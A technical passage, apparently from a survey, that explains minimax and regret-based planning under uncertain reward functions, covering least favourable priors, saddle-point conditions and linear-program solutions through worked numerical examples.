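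For example, suppose one model scores two responses 3 and 1, while another scores them 1 and 2. If we add 5 to the second model's scores, the minima are 3 and 1 and the first response wins. If we subtract 5 instead, the minima are −4 and −3 and the second response wins. *Helping or Herding?* addresses this with an extra training penalty that pushes the two scores in each compared pair to add up to zero, which gives the models a common reference point.

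A constant added at every step can mislead even a Bayes planner if some policies end the task sooner than others. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that, under a standard model of preferences, people's comparisons cannot reveal such a constant, although it can change the optimal policy. For example, an extra reward of 1 per step favours policies that delay reaching the goal. The Bayes and regret choices are therefore invariant only if the shift adds the same total to every policy.

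### The scale of each candidate

Multiplying r2 by 10 affects all three planners. Under r2, A now returns 0, B returns 80 and C returns 50. At a prior of 0.6 for r1, the average returns are 6, 32 and 23, so the Bayes policy changes from A to B. For a Bayes planner, this rescaling is equivalent to keeping the original r2 and lowering the probability of r1 from 0.6 to about 0.13. A prior over candidate rewards therefore means little until the planner has fixed the scales of those rewards.

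The two minimax policies move in opposite directions. Because rewards under r2 are now so high, the maximin planner guards mainly against a low reward under r1 and leans towards A. The regret planner's largest possible regret is under r2, so it leans towards B.

| Change to r2 | Bayes, r1 at 0.6 | Maximin return | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | 20% A, 80% C |
| Add 3 | A | 30% A, 70% C | 20% A, 80% C |
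| Multiply by 10 | B | 82% A, 18% C | 71% B, 29% C |

If we multiply both rewards by the same positive number, or add the same constant to both, every entry in the first row stays the same.

### Regret in the running example

Return, regret and comparison with a default policy are versions of the same criterion. In each case the planner chooses a policy to minimise

maxᵢ [ b(rᵢ) − J(π, rᵢ) ],

where b(r) is a reference level for reward r. Setting b to 0 gives the maximin criterion, and setting it to V*(r) gives minimax regret. If b(r) is the return of a fixed default policy, the planner minimises the largest shortfall from that default.

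The best returns in the running example are 10 under r1 and 8 under r2, so the regrets are as follows.

| Policy | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 20% A, 80% C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

To find the lottery in the last row, let a be the probability of A and 1 − a that of C. The regret is 5 − 5a under r1 and 3 + 5a under r2, and both equal 4 at a = 0.2. If r1 and r2 are equally likely, the average regret is 4 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so every lottery has an average regret of at least 4. A policy's largest regret is at least its average, so no policy can have a largest regret below 4.

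Adding 2 to r2 raises its best return to 10, equal to the best return under r1, and the same lottery is then the maximin policy. In this sense, using regret still sets a zero point for each candidate, at the best return that any policy could achieve under it.

Regret also works better with boxes, where each option's reward varies independently within a range. If A's reward can be anything from 0 to 10 and B's anything from 0 to 8, while C's is always 5, then a lottery of 20% A and 80% C still has a largest regret of 4. Under the pointwise-lowest reward, C is the best option and the lottery has a regret of only 1, so that reward is not the worst case.

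If a cost limit restricts the planner, Lazzati and Metelli measure regret only against policies that respect the limit. Otherwise the planner would have regret for returns it could not earn within the limit. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider a weaker benchmark, the best a planner could do knowing the prior but not which candidate is true. With this benchmark the game generally has no value. A planner who sees the prior first can always achieve zero regret, but in the running example a planner who commits first cannot guarantee regret below 4.

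### Default policies, experts and normalised ranges

Measuring against a default policy removes the effect of shifts, but it strongly favours the default. If C is the default, A gains 5 under r1 and loses 5 under r2, while B loses 5 and gains 3. No lottery improves on C under both rewards, so the planner stays with C. It would also stay with A or B if either were the default. The planner can guarantee a gain only if some policy beats the default under every candidate reward. If the default returned 4 under r1 and 3 under r2, the best policy would be 10% A and 90% C, with a guaranteed gain of 1.5.

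*Inverse Reward Design* describes how the same effect can arise by accident from the way features are encoded. If one of two actions happens to be encoded as zero on every feature, a worst-case planner will choose it unless the other action is better under every sampled reward. Of three reference levels compared, the average features from the training environment worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

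Syed and Schapire use an expert's policy as the reference level. Their planner can do better than the expert because they assume that more of each feature is never bad. In a driving simulator, where the features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, the choice of expert affected how the car drove even though the candidate rewards were the same. One expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. The planner kept to top speed, because slowing down would have counted as a loss under the candidate that values only speed, but it had 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit things, and the planner then drove at medium speed without any collisions.

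If the planner does not know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Any departure from the expert's total for that feature then counts as a loss under one of the two. If the planner does this for every feature, the best guaranteed gain is zero and the planner imitates the expert, however bad the expert is. For explicit imitation, Lazzati and Metelli give the loss |J(π₀, r) − J(π, r)|, where π₀ is the policy to imitate. This loss penalises doing better than π₀ as much as doing worse.

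Syed and Schapire also ran their planner without an expert, which amounts to setting the reference level to zero. The car drove at medium speed and had no collisions. However, their coding of the features kept speed at ½ or above and the other two at ½ or below, so speed could never be strictly the worst feature. A slow, careful car would have had the same worst-case guarantee.

The planner can handle shifts and scales together by rescaling each candidate reward so that its worst policy returns 0 and its best returns 1. In the running example, C then returns 0.5 under r1 and 0.625 under r2, and the maximin policy is 11% A and 89% C. Since the best return is 1 under every candidate, regret is 1 minus return, so maximin return and minimax regret select the same policy.

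This remedy is also arbitrary, because it depends on the worst available policy. Suppose we add an option D that scores 0 under r1 and −8 under r2. Nobody would choose D, but it doubles the range of r2 and raises the probability of A from 11% to 38%. Normalisation also fails for the zero reward, which has no range. A more basic objection is that normalisation erases real differences in stakes. If r2 represents serious injuries and r1 minor delays, r2 should have the wider range.

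### Choosing between return and regret

Return is the natural measure if its zero and its units mean the same thing under every candidate, as they might if all the candidates are measured in money. The planner can then guarantee a minimum return, which minimising regret does not guarantee. In the running example, a planner who needs an expected return of 5 under both rewards should choose C, which returns 5 under each, because the minimax-regret policy returns only 4 under r2.

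Maximising the worst-case return also gives priority to the candidates under which every option does badly. Suppose option X returns 10 under one candidate and 1 under another, while Y returns 8 and 2. The maximin planner chooses Y. The minimax-regret planner chooses X with probability 2/3, because X returns 2 more than Y under the first candidate and only 1 less under the second. If going from 1 to 2 matters more than going from 8 to 10, and the rewards do not already reflect this, the maximin choice is more sensible.

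Regret is the better measure when the candidate rewards come from demonstrations or comparisons, because these leave the zero points arbitrary. It also penalises a policy only for losses that another policy would have avoided. But it still requires the rewards to have comparable scales, and adding an option that the planner never uses can change its benchmark V*(r).

Regan and Boutilier prefer regret and consider maximin policies too conservative. They tested both criteria on 20 random problems in which the planner could ask about the bounds on individual rewards. The regret planner had much lower true regret, and on average it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions about 50 unknown rewards. Except in the early stages, it also had a better guaranteed return than the maximin planner, partly because it asked better questions. The experiment therefore does not isolate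 how the criterion affects the choice of policy. The candidate sets were also boxes, where maximin uses only the lower bounds.

Regret took more computation than maximin in these tests. The maximin planner solved a pair of linear programs, while the exact regret method repeatedly solved an optimisation problem with a binary variable for every state-action pair, and was feasible only for small MDPs. An approximation that relaxed these variables was far faster, with an average error well under 10%. For a short list of candidates, regret adds little computation, because the planner only has to solve one ordinary MDP per candidate to find V*(r).

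## What the least favourable prior is and how to recognise it

Once the planner has fixed the candidate rewards and chosen between return and regret, the worst-case problem determines a least favourable prior as well as a policy, so the planner needs no opinion about which candidate is true. Every minimax policy is a best reply to this prior, which connects the worst-case problem with ordinary planning for a single reward function.

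### Definitions for return and for regret

Let p be a prior over the candidates r1, …, rn, and let r̄(p) = Σ pᵢ rᵢ be its mean reward. A prior is least favourable for return if it minimises the best expected return that a planner who knows the prior can achieve:

min over p of max over π of Σ pᵢ J(π, rᵢ)

A prior is least favourable for regret if it maximises the smallest expected regret that such a planner can achieve:

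max over p of min over π of Σ pᵢ [V*(rᵢ) − J(π, rᵢ)]

In both definitions, the adversary first announces a lottery over the candidates, and the planner then responds. The table shows what the planner can achieve in the running example.

| Probability of r1 | Best reply | Best expected return | Smallest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 8 | 0 |
| 3/8 | B or C | 5 | 3.75 |
| 0.45 | C | 5 | 3.9 |
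| 1/2 | A or C | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | A | 6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | A | 10 | 0 |

The best expected return reaches its minimum of 5 at every probability from 3/8 to 1/2, while the smallest expected regret reaches its maximum of 4 only at 1/2.

### For return, only the mean reward matters

The planner's best reply to p is an optimal policy for r̄(p), so the best expected return is V*(r̄(p)). As p varies, r̄(p) runs through every weighted average of the candidates, which is their convex hull. Finding a least favourable prior for return therefore means solving

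min of V*(r) over all r in the convex hull of the candidates.

The solution is the reward function in the hull under which a planner who knows it can get the least reward. It need not be one of the candidates. In the running example, the mean reward at a probability of 1/2 is 5 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, which matches neither r1 nor r2.

V* is convex because it is the pointwise maximum of the functions ⟨μ, r⟩, one for each occupancy measure μ, and each is linear in r. Finding the least favourable mean reward is therefore a convex problem, so any local minimum is global.

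Two priors with the same mean reward are equally unfavourable for return, even if they spread their probability differently. Suppose we add a third candidate, r3, with values 5, 4 and 5. A prior that puts all its probability on r3 has the same mean reward as an even split between r1 and r2, so it is also least favourable for return. A planner with this prior knows the true reward but still can't get a return above 5.

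### For regret, the prior maximises the value of knowing the reward

The average of V*(rᵢ) does not depend on the policy, so the smallest expected regret under p is

Σ pᵢ V*(rᵢ) − V*(r̄(p)).

In decision theory, the expected value of perfect information under a given prior is the average return of a planner who learns the true reward before acting, minus the best average return of a planner who doesn't. A least favourable prior for regret makes this difference as large as possible.

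This value is never negative. If π̂ is optimal for the mean reward, then

V*(r̄(p)) = Σ pᵢ J(π̂, rᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ V*(rᵢ).

The two sides are equal only if π̂ is optimal for every candidate that has positive probability. In the running example with the prior at 1/2, a planner who knows the reward gets (10 + 8)/2 = 9 on average and one who doesn't gets 5, so knowing the reward adds 4.

For regret, the spread of the prior matters as well as its mean. The prior that is certain of r3 was least favourable for return, but its expected regret is zero because it leaves no uncertainty about the reward. A prior that is certain of one candidate can be least favourable for regret only if some policy is optimal under every candidate.

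A planner who does not reply optimally to the prior adds to this unavoidable regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any policy's expected regret equals the Bayes policy's expected regret plus the amount by which the policy's expected return falls short of the Bayes policy's. At a prior of 1/2, option B has regrets of 10 and 0, which average 5. Of that 5, 4 is the value of knowing the reward, and 1 comes from choosing B, which returns 4 on average, instead of A or C, which return 5.

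A graph with the probability of r1 on the horizontal axis shows both definitions. Each policy is a straight line from its return under r2 on the left to its return under r1 on the right, and V*(r̄(p)) is the upper edge of all these lines. It falls along B's line from 8 to 5, stays flat along C's line between 3/8 and 1/2, and rises along A's line to 10. The least favourable priors for return are all the points on the flat stretch, where the curve is lowest. Expected regret is the vertical gap between this curve and the straight line joining its endpoints, at heights 8 and 10. That line slopes upwards, so the gap widens along the flat stretch and is largest at its right-hand end, 1/2.

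### A two-part test

To recognise a solution, the planner can check a policy π* and a prior p* together. They form a saddle point for return if they satisfy two conditions:

- **Best reply:** no policy has a higher expected return than π* under p*.
- **Support:** p* gives positive probability only to candidates under which π* has its lowest return.

If both conditions hold, π* is a maximin policy. The support condition means that π* never earns less than its average under p*, and as shown earlier, a Bayes policy with this property is maximin.

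The prior p* is then least favourable as well. For any other prior p,

V*(r̄(p)) ≥ Σ pᵢ J(π*, rᵢ) ≥ minᵢ J(π*, rᵢ) = V*(r̄(p*)).

The test for regret has the same best-reply condition, because expected return and expected regret rank policies identically under a fixed prior. But the support condition changes, so that p* may give positive probability only to candidates under which π* has its *largest regret*.

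The converse is also true. Let π* be any maximin policy and p* any least favourable prior for return. By von Neumann's theorem, the lowest return of π* and the best expected return under p* both equal v. The expected return of π* under p* lies between them, so it also equals v. Hence π* is a best reply to p*, and p* gives zero probability to any candidate under which the return of π* exceeds v.

So every minimax policy forms a saddle point with every least favourable prior, and the planner need not match a particular policy to a particular prior. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) uses the same fact in a statistical problem, where the minimax rule is Bayes optimal under every least favourable prior.

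In the running example, C returns 5 under both rewards, so the support condition holds for any prior. The best-reply condition requires 5 ≥ 10p and 5 ≥ 8(1 − p), where p is the probability of r1, so 3/8 ≤ p ≤ 1/2. The minimax-regret policy, 20% A and 80% C, has a regret of 4 under both rewards, so again only the best-reply condition restricts the prior. A lottery is a best reply only if each of its options is one, so A and C must have the same expected return. Therefore 10p = 5, and the only least favourable prior for regret is p = 1/2.

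Each of these policies does equally well under every candidate, but a minimax policy need not. In the earlier example whose only options return (3, 10) and (2, 1), the maximin planner always picks the first option. The least favourable prior puts all its weight on the candidate under which that option returns 3. A lottery with a probability of 1/8 on the first option would return 2.125 under both candidates, which is less than the 3 that the first option guarantees.

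Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, state that if the game has a value, some policy with equal returns everywhere is optimal for some prior. This example is an exception, because the first option beats that lottery under both candidates. The equality holds only among candidates with positive prior probability. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove this version and point out that the minimax decision generally does not equalise the loss over all possibilities.

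### The bandit with 21 arms

Eysenbach and colleagues describe a bandit in which the goal is arm 0 or one of arms 11 to 20, and the loss is the squared distance between the chosen arm and the goal. The maximin choice is arm 10, which has a loss of 100 if the goal is 0 or 20, and between 1 and 81 if the goal is 11 to 19. By the support condition, a least favourable prior can therefore give positive probability only to goals 0 and 20.

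Let q be the probability of goal 20. The average goal is then 20q, and the best reply is the arm nearest to it. Arm 10 is a best reply if 20q is from 9.5 to 10.5, which means q is from 19/40 to 21/40. At q = 19/40, for example, the variance of the goal is 99.75. Arm 10 is 0.5 from the average goal, which adds 0.5² = 0.25, so the expected loss is 100.

Every goal is also an available arm, so the best achievable loss is zero under each candidate and regret equals loss. The range from 19/40 to 21/40 therefore applies to both criteria.

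Eysenbach and colleagues also computed a least favourable prior for a planning task in which a simulated point crosses a plane with nine zones. Each candidate reward function rewards progress towards the goal and adds a bonus or penalty of 10 for one zone. Their prior made penalties most likely in the corner and central zones, and they compare it to a barricade. If the point can reach the goal without entering any zone, that route has the same return under every candidate, like C in the running example. Any prior then meets the support condition, so the prior only has to ensure that no route through a zone is better on average.

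### Existence

With finitely many candidates, a least favourable prior always exists, because V*(r̄(p)) is continuous in p, the set of priors is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set attains its minimum. The expected regret attains its maximum for the same reason.

An infinite set of candidate reward functions also works if it is closed and bounded. Its convex hull is then closed and bounded too, so V* has a minimum on the hull.

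Without closedness, there may be no least favourable prior. Suppose the candidates are r₁, r₂, r₃, …, and candidate rₖ pays 1/k for every option. The adversary can bring the planner's return arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero, so for every prior there is a less favourable one. The game still has a value of zero. Grünwald and Dawid note that a game with a value may lack a least favourable distribution, a minimax decision or both. In their version for finitely many outcomes and bounded losses, a least favourable distribution exists if the set of distributions is closed and convex. A minimax decision also exists if the set of achievable loss vectors is closed, which is always true when there are finitely many actions.

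For more general statistical problems, *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) obtains a saddle point from compactness and semicontinuity. Semicontinuity here means that each decision rule's expected loss does not drop suddenly when a sequence of priors reaches its limit, so the adversary loses nothing by choosing the limit.

### How many least favourable priors there are

The number of least favourable priors depends on the minimax policy. In the running example, C is strictly better than A and B at any probability between 3/8 and 1/2, so the prior can move within that range without changing the best reply. When every minimax policy is a lottery, the prior must make the options in the lottery tie, so fewer priors qualify. With two candidates, usually only one does.

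Redundant candidates also create multiple solutions. When the list includes r3 as well as r1 and r2, the adversary can replace an even split between r1 and r2 with r3 without changing the mean reward, so many priors with that mean are least favourable for return.

Statistical problems differ in the same way. In *When is statistical evidence strong enough?*, the least favourable priors include those that are symmetric around zero and not concentrated at one point. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) reports Jörg Stoye's 2009 result that, in a problem of choosing whether to adopt a treatment, a least favourable prior must consist of two points symmetric around zero.

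Lim and Park stress that a least favourable prior depends on the criterion and the available decision rules, whereas a Bayesian's prior does not. If we remove C from the running example, the least favourable prior must make A and B tie. If p is the probability of r1, this requires 10p = 8(1 − p), so p is 4/9 for both return and regret. With C available, 4/9 is one of many solutions for return but is not a solution for regret.

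### How many candidates the prior needs

However long the list of candidates, some least favourable prior uses only a few of them. Take a saddle point for return with value v, and let μ* be the occupancy measure of its policy. By the support condition, every candidate with positive probability satisfies

⟨μ*, r⟩ = v.

In a problem with d state-action pairs, reward functions are points in d dimensions, and this equation restricts the candidates to a flat subspace of dimension d − 1. Carathéodory's theorem states that any weighted average of points in a space of dimension k is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. The least favourable mean reward is therefore a weighted average of at most d candidates. With ten states and four actions, 40 candidates are enough, even if the list has a million.

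The same bound holds for regret. The planner can subtract a constant from each candidate so that its best return becomes zero. Each policy's return is then the negative of its regret, so the argument for return applies to the shifted candidates.

Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, uses this geometry for an experimenter who sees one noisy measurement of each of J treatments and then picks a treatment. The prior is over lists of the treatments' true mean outcomes. Some least favourable prior for regret gives positive probability to at most J lists, and Joo proves that it uses exactly J, one for each treatment that might be best. Without measurements, fewer candidates may be enough, as in the bandit, which has 21 arms but whose least favourable priors use two goals.

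### Why the uniform prior is usually not the answer

A least favourable prior has to make the decision hard, and uncertainty about the reward matters only if it affects the choice of policy. The uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over a finite list of candidate rewards, is therefore not necessarily least favourable, even though it has the highest Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain a distribution is.

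Grünwald and Dawid explain the relation through a generalised entropy, defined as the smallest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve under a distribution. Each decision problem has its own generalised entropy, and the least favourable distribution maximises it. The generalised entropy is Shannon's when the task is to state a probability distribution and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. It is the variance when the task is to guess a number and the loss is squared error. For planning with uncertain rewards, it is −V*(r̄(p)) under the return criterion and the value of knowing the reward under the regret criterion.

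The bandit shows how widely these measures can differ. Under the uniform prior over the eleven goals, the best arm has an average loss of 27.4. Under a least favourable prior, the best average loss is 100, even though only the two extreme goals are possible.

In the running example, the uniform prior is least favourable for both criteria only because of the particular numbers. If r2 is multiplied by 10, the maximin lottery combines A and C. They tie when 10p = 5p + 50(1 − p), so the least favourable probability of r1 is 10/11. For regret, B and C must tie instead, and the probability is 6/7. Under the uniform prior, the planner would choose B, which returns nothing under r1.

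The uniform prior also depends on how the planner writes the list. If the original list contains r1 twice, the uniform prior gives r1 a probability of 2/3 and is no longer least favourable. The duplicate does not change any policy's worst case or the least favourable mean rewards.

Symmetry can make the uniform prior least favourable. Suppose any two candidates can trade places without changing the problem, provided the options are relabelled to match. Relabelling a least favourable prior then gives another one, and the average of all its relabelled versions is uniform. The best expected return is convex in the prior, so averaging cannot raise it, and the uniform prior is least favourable too. Grand-Clément's example has this symmetry, with two options that each return 1 under one candidate and 0 under the other.

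Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the worst prior can differ from the uniform prior when the agent learns while acting. They studied a bandit with two arms, each of which pays out with an unknown probability, and searched among independent Beta priors, which can be bell-shaped, flat or U-shaped between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm, which puts slightly more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform Beta(1, 1). With more arms or a higher discount factor, the worst prior was less spread out.

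They also generated sets of 16 random MDPs and compared the minimax policy with the Bayes policy for the uniform prior. The minimax policy minimises worst-case regret by definition, but its worst-case regret was much lower than the Bayes policy's, so the uniform prior was a poor substitute for the least favourable one in these problems.

### Which versions of the game have a value

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their theorems for a finite set of MDPs with a known reward function, unknown transition probabilities and a finite horizon. Policies may depend on the states and actions so far. They show that, for both expected return and expected regret, it makes no difference whether the planner or the adversary commits first, provided the planner can randomise.

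Their proof applies von Neumann's theorem to a finite matrix game like the one for candidate rewards, except that the columns are MDPs. The argument does not depend on how the MDPs differ, so it also works for a finite list of reward functions.

They also prove that, for a fixed policy, the largest expected regret over all priors equals the largest regret over individual MDPs. An adversary who knows the policy therefore gains nothing by randomising over MDPs, and needs to do so only when it must commit without knowing the policy.

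The exception concerns the weaker benchmark described earlier, the return of a planner who knows the prior but not the true candidate. For candidate rewards, the shortfall from this benchmark is

V*(r̄(p)) − J(π, r̄(p)).

A planner who sees the prior p first can always bring the shortfall to zero, so this benchmark does not single out a least favourable prior. If the planner commits first, the shortfall is a convex function of p, so it is largest when p puts all its probability on one candidate, where it equals ordinary regret. Von Neumann's theorem does not apply because V*(r̄(p)) is not linear in p.

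Kleine Buening and colleagues state this result for sets that contain two MDPs with no optimal policy in common, but it also holds under the weaker condition that no single policy is optimal for all the candidates. Suppose three options return (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) under three candidates. Any two candidates share an optimal option, but a planner who commits first cannot bring the largest regret below 1/3.

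They leave open whether the game can have a value when the planner may use only deterministic policies, and conjecture that it generally does not. When the agent never observes the rewards, the running example without C shows that the game can lack a value. A deterministic planner who commits first is guaranteed only 0, but one who replies to a prior always gets at least 4.44.

### Best replies that are not minimax

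Every minimax policy is a best reply to the least favourable prior, but a best reply need not be minimax. Suppose again that we add 3 to every return under r2:

| Policy | Return under r1 | Return under r2 | Average at p = 1/2 | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 11 | 5.5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 30% A, 70% C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The only least favourable prior for return is now p = 1/2. A, C and every lottery between them are best replies to it, each with an average return of 6.5. But A guarantees only 3 and C only 5. Of these policies, only the lottery that chooses A with probability 30% satisfies the support condition.

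On the graph, the lowest point of V*(r̄(p)) is now the corner where the lines for A and C cross. From left to right, A's line rises by 7 and C's falls by 3. The maximin policy mixes A and C with weights 0.3 and 0.7, which makes its line horizontal because 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.

Ties of this kind are unavoidable when no deterministic policy is minimax. The minimax lottery can then be a best reply only if every deterministic policy in it is also a best reply, yet each of these policies has a worse guarantee than the lottery. A standard planning algorithm that is given the least favourable mean reward and returns a deterministic policy will therefore never return a minimax one.

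In the example with two actions that each pay 1 under one candidate, every policy is a best reply to the least favourable prior, so the prior does not help in choosing a policy. Grünwald and Dawid make the same point about guessing the outcome of a binary event. Every lottery between the two guesses is optimal against the least favourable distribution, but only the even lottery is minimax. They write that knowing the least favourable distribution is "of no help whatsoever" in finding the minimax decision here.

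Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the expected regret of the Bayes policy under the worst prior equals the value of the game. They warn that this regret is an average over the prior, so it does not bound the policy's regret under each candidate. In an experiment with two MDPs and five time steps, they found the worst prior at a corner where best replies tied. The minimax policy mixed these replies and had the same regret in both MDPs.

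Eysenbach and colleagues identify the minimax policy with the Bayes policy for the least favourable prior. The theorem they cite is correct, but it assumes the support condition, which is that the particular Bayes policy's average loss equals its largest loss. Their method chooses the prior that minimises the best expected return, and this alone does not ensure that the Bayes policy it selects meets the condition.

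In their bandit, the gap matters only at the ends of the range. If goal 20 has probability 1/2, arm 10 is the only best reply. If that probability is 21/40, arms 10 and 11 tie with an average loss of 100, but arm 11's largest loss is 121.

Their navigation task shows why one least favourable prior may be more useful than another. Suppose there is no discounting and the point can reach the goal without entering a zone. If a bonus and a penalty are equally likely in every zone, the uncertain part of each zone's reward has mean zero. This prior is least favourable for return, but under it routes through the zones tie with the safe route. A prior that makes penalties somewhat more likely than bonuses in every zone is also least favourable, and it breaks the tie in favour of avoiding the zones.

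This problem does not arise when some least favourable prior has a unique best reply, because every minimax policy must then be that reply, by the converse of the saddle-point test. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) uses this fact to prove that its decision rules are the only equilibrium rules. In the original running example, a planner who picks any prior strictly between 3/8 and 1/2 will therefore find the maximin policy C.

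### Estimating a coin's bias

The statistical problems for which Wald developed the theory often have a unique Bayes rule. Suppose a statistician tosses a coin 25 times, sees X heads and must estimate the probability θ of heads under squared error loss.

*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* describes a guess-and-verify method for such problems: guess a prior, derive its Bayes rule, and check that the rule's average loss equals its largest loss. For the coin, a convenient guess is a Beta(a, a) prior, which is symmetric around ½. The Bayes estimate is the posterior mean, (X + a)/(25 + 2a). Its expected squared error is the sum of its variance and its squared bias:

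[25θ(1 − θ) + a²(1 − 2θ)²] / (25 + 2a)² = [a² + (25 − 4a²)θ(1 − θ)] / (25 + 2a)²

The term with θ vanishes when a = 2.5. The prior is then Beta(2.5, 2.5), the estimate is (X + 2.5)/30, and the expected squared error is 6.25/900 = 1/144, or about 0.0069, whatever the coin's bias. This constant error satisfies the support condition, and the best-reply condition holds because the estimate is the posterior mean. So the estimate is minimax and the prior is least favourable.

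The uniform prior gives the estimate (X + 1)/27. Its average squared error under that prior is about 0.0062, so the uniform prior is more favourable to the statistician than Beta(2.5, 2.5). The estimate's average squared error is largest at θ = ½, where it is about 0.0086. The least favourable prior puts more weight near ½, where the tosses are most variable.

The minimax estimate has a smaller worst-case expected squared error than the ordinary estimate X/25, whose largest value is 0.01, at θ = ½. But X/25 is more accurate when θ is below about 0.22 or above about 0.78.

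The Bayes rule is unique here because squared error is strictly convex. For each number of heads, the posterior mean is the single best estimate, and choosing randomly between two different estimates is always worse than using their average. The least favourable prior is not unique, because the Bayes estimates and their average error depend only on the prior's first 26 moments (the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ²⁶). Any other prior with the same moments is also least favourable, including one with just 14 possible biases.

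A problem can avoid ties without strict convexity. In Joo's problem, the regret is linear in the probabilities of choosing each treatment, as in planning. But the experimenter chooses after seeing continuous measurements, and the measurements for which two treatments tie have probability zero. The Bayes rule is unique apart from these cases, so it is minimax. An agent that gets no evidence about its reward has no such measurements to break a tie, so a tie at the least favourable prior can affect everything it does.

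## Computing the policy and the prior, and checking the result

The best method for finding a minimax policy and a least favourable prior depends on the size of the planning problem and on how the planner describes the candidate set. For a small MDP and a short list of candidates, solving one linear program gives both the policy and the prior. For larger problems, the planner solves many ordinary planning problems in turn to get an approximate answer, which needs checking.

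### A linear program for a short list of candidates

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. The worst-case problem takes this form because return is linear in the occupancy measure. Grand-Clément adds a variable t for the guaranteed return and solves

maximise t
subject to t ≤ ⟨μ, rᵢ⟩ for every candidate rᵢ, where μ is an occupancy measure.

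The constraints on μ are one conservation equation per state and μ ≥ 0. With ten states, four actions and 100 candidates, the program has 41 variables and 110 constraints besides μ ≥ 0, whereas the matrix game has over a million rows. The planner then converts μ into a stationary policy.

For regret, the planner first solves one ordinary MDP per candidate to find V*(rᵢ), and then solves

minimise δ
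subject to δ ≥ V*(rᵢ) − ⟨μ, rᵢ⟩ for every candidate rᵢ, where μ is an occupancy measure.

The least favourable prior comes from the dual, a second linear program with one variable, or multiplier, for each constraint of the first. The two programs have the same optimal value. Let pᵢ be the multiplier on candidate i's constraint, V(s) the multiplier on the conservation equation for state s, and d(s) the probability of starting in s. The dual of the return program is

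minimise Σ d(s) V(s)
subject to V(s) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a,

with pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = 1. For a fixed p, this is the standard linear program for the optimal value of an MDP with the mean reward r̄(p). Minimising over p as well gives the least favourable prior. The same derivation works for regret, with the constants V*(rᵢ) carried along.

A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. For pᵢ, this is the support condition from the saddle-point test. Likewise, μ(s, a) can be positive only if the dual constraint for s and a holds with equality, which is the best-reply condition. Most solvers report the multipliers along with the solution, sometimes with the opposite sign.

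In the running example with 3 added to every return under r2, the program is to maximise t subject to

t ≤ 10a + 5c and t ≤ 3a + 11b + 8c,

where a, b and c are probabilities that add up to 1. The solution is a = 0.3, c = 0.7 and t = 6.5, and both multipliers are ½. A multiplier also measures how much the guarantee depends on its candidate. If every return under r1 rose by 0.1, the guarantee would rise by half as much, to 6.55.

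The simplex method, a common way to solve linear programs, returns a corner of the set of solutions. With n candidates, the total number of actions a corner solution uses across the states it visits is at most the number of those states plus n − 1. With two candidates, the policy therefore randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions.

The choice of solver can also affect which prior the planner gets. In the original running example, every probability of r1 from 3/8 to 1/2 is least favourable for return. The simplex method returns one of the endpoints, where C ties with another option. An interior-point method normally returns a probability between them, where C is the only best reply.

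### When inequalities describe the candidates

Suppose the candidate set contains every reward r that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, Gr ≤ h, and that this set is bounded. Listing its corners may be impossible. For a given policy, however, the lowest return is itself the solution of a linear program, which minimises ⟨μ, r⟩ subject to Gr ≤ h. The dual of this inner program is a maximisation, so the planner can merge it with the outer maximisation over policies:

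maximise −⟨h, z⟩
subject to Gᵀz + μ = 0 and z ≥ 0, where μ is an occupancy measure.

The size of this program grows with the number of inequalities, not the number of corners. Separate intervals for 50 rewards give 100 inequalities but 2⁵⁰ corners. The multipliers on the equation Gᵀz + μ = 0 are, up to sign, the least favourable mean reward.

Grand-Clément extends the method to sets described by finitely many convex constraints, provided that the inner problem and its dual have the same value. For other closed, bounded convex sets, the planner can use primal-dual algorithms, which alternately improve the policy and the reward. These algorithms require only a way to optimise simple functions over the candidate set.

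Merging does not work for regret because, for a fixed policy, the adversary maximises V*(r) − ⟨μ, r⟩, which is convex in r. A convex function can have local maxima at many corners, and no linear dual turns this search into a minimisation. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) reports that Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that computing minimax regret for a polytope of rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from describing the candidate rewards by inequalities. If the planner can list the corners, the regret program above still applies.

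Even checking a given policy is difficult when the transitions are uncertain. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for general polytopes of transition probabilities, deciding whether a policy's regret stays below a threshold is as hard as deciding whether polynomial inequalities hold for all real numbers. In one of their examples, two policies differ in return by x(1 − x)/(4 − x), where x is an unknown probability. This difference is largest at x ≈ 0.54, between the endpoints, where it equals 7 − 4√3, or about 0.07. When the rewards are uncertain instead, some corner of the polytope always attains the largest regret, so the adversary never needs to search the interior.

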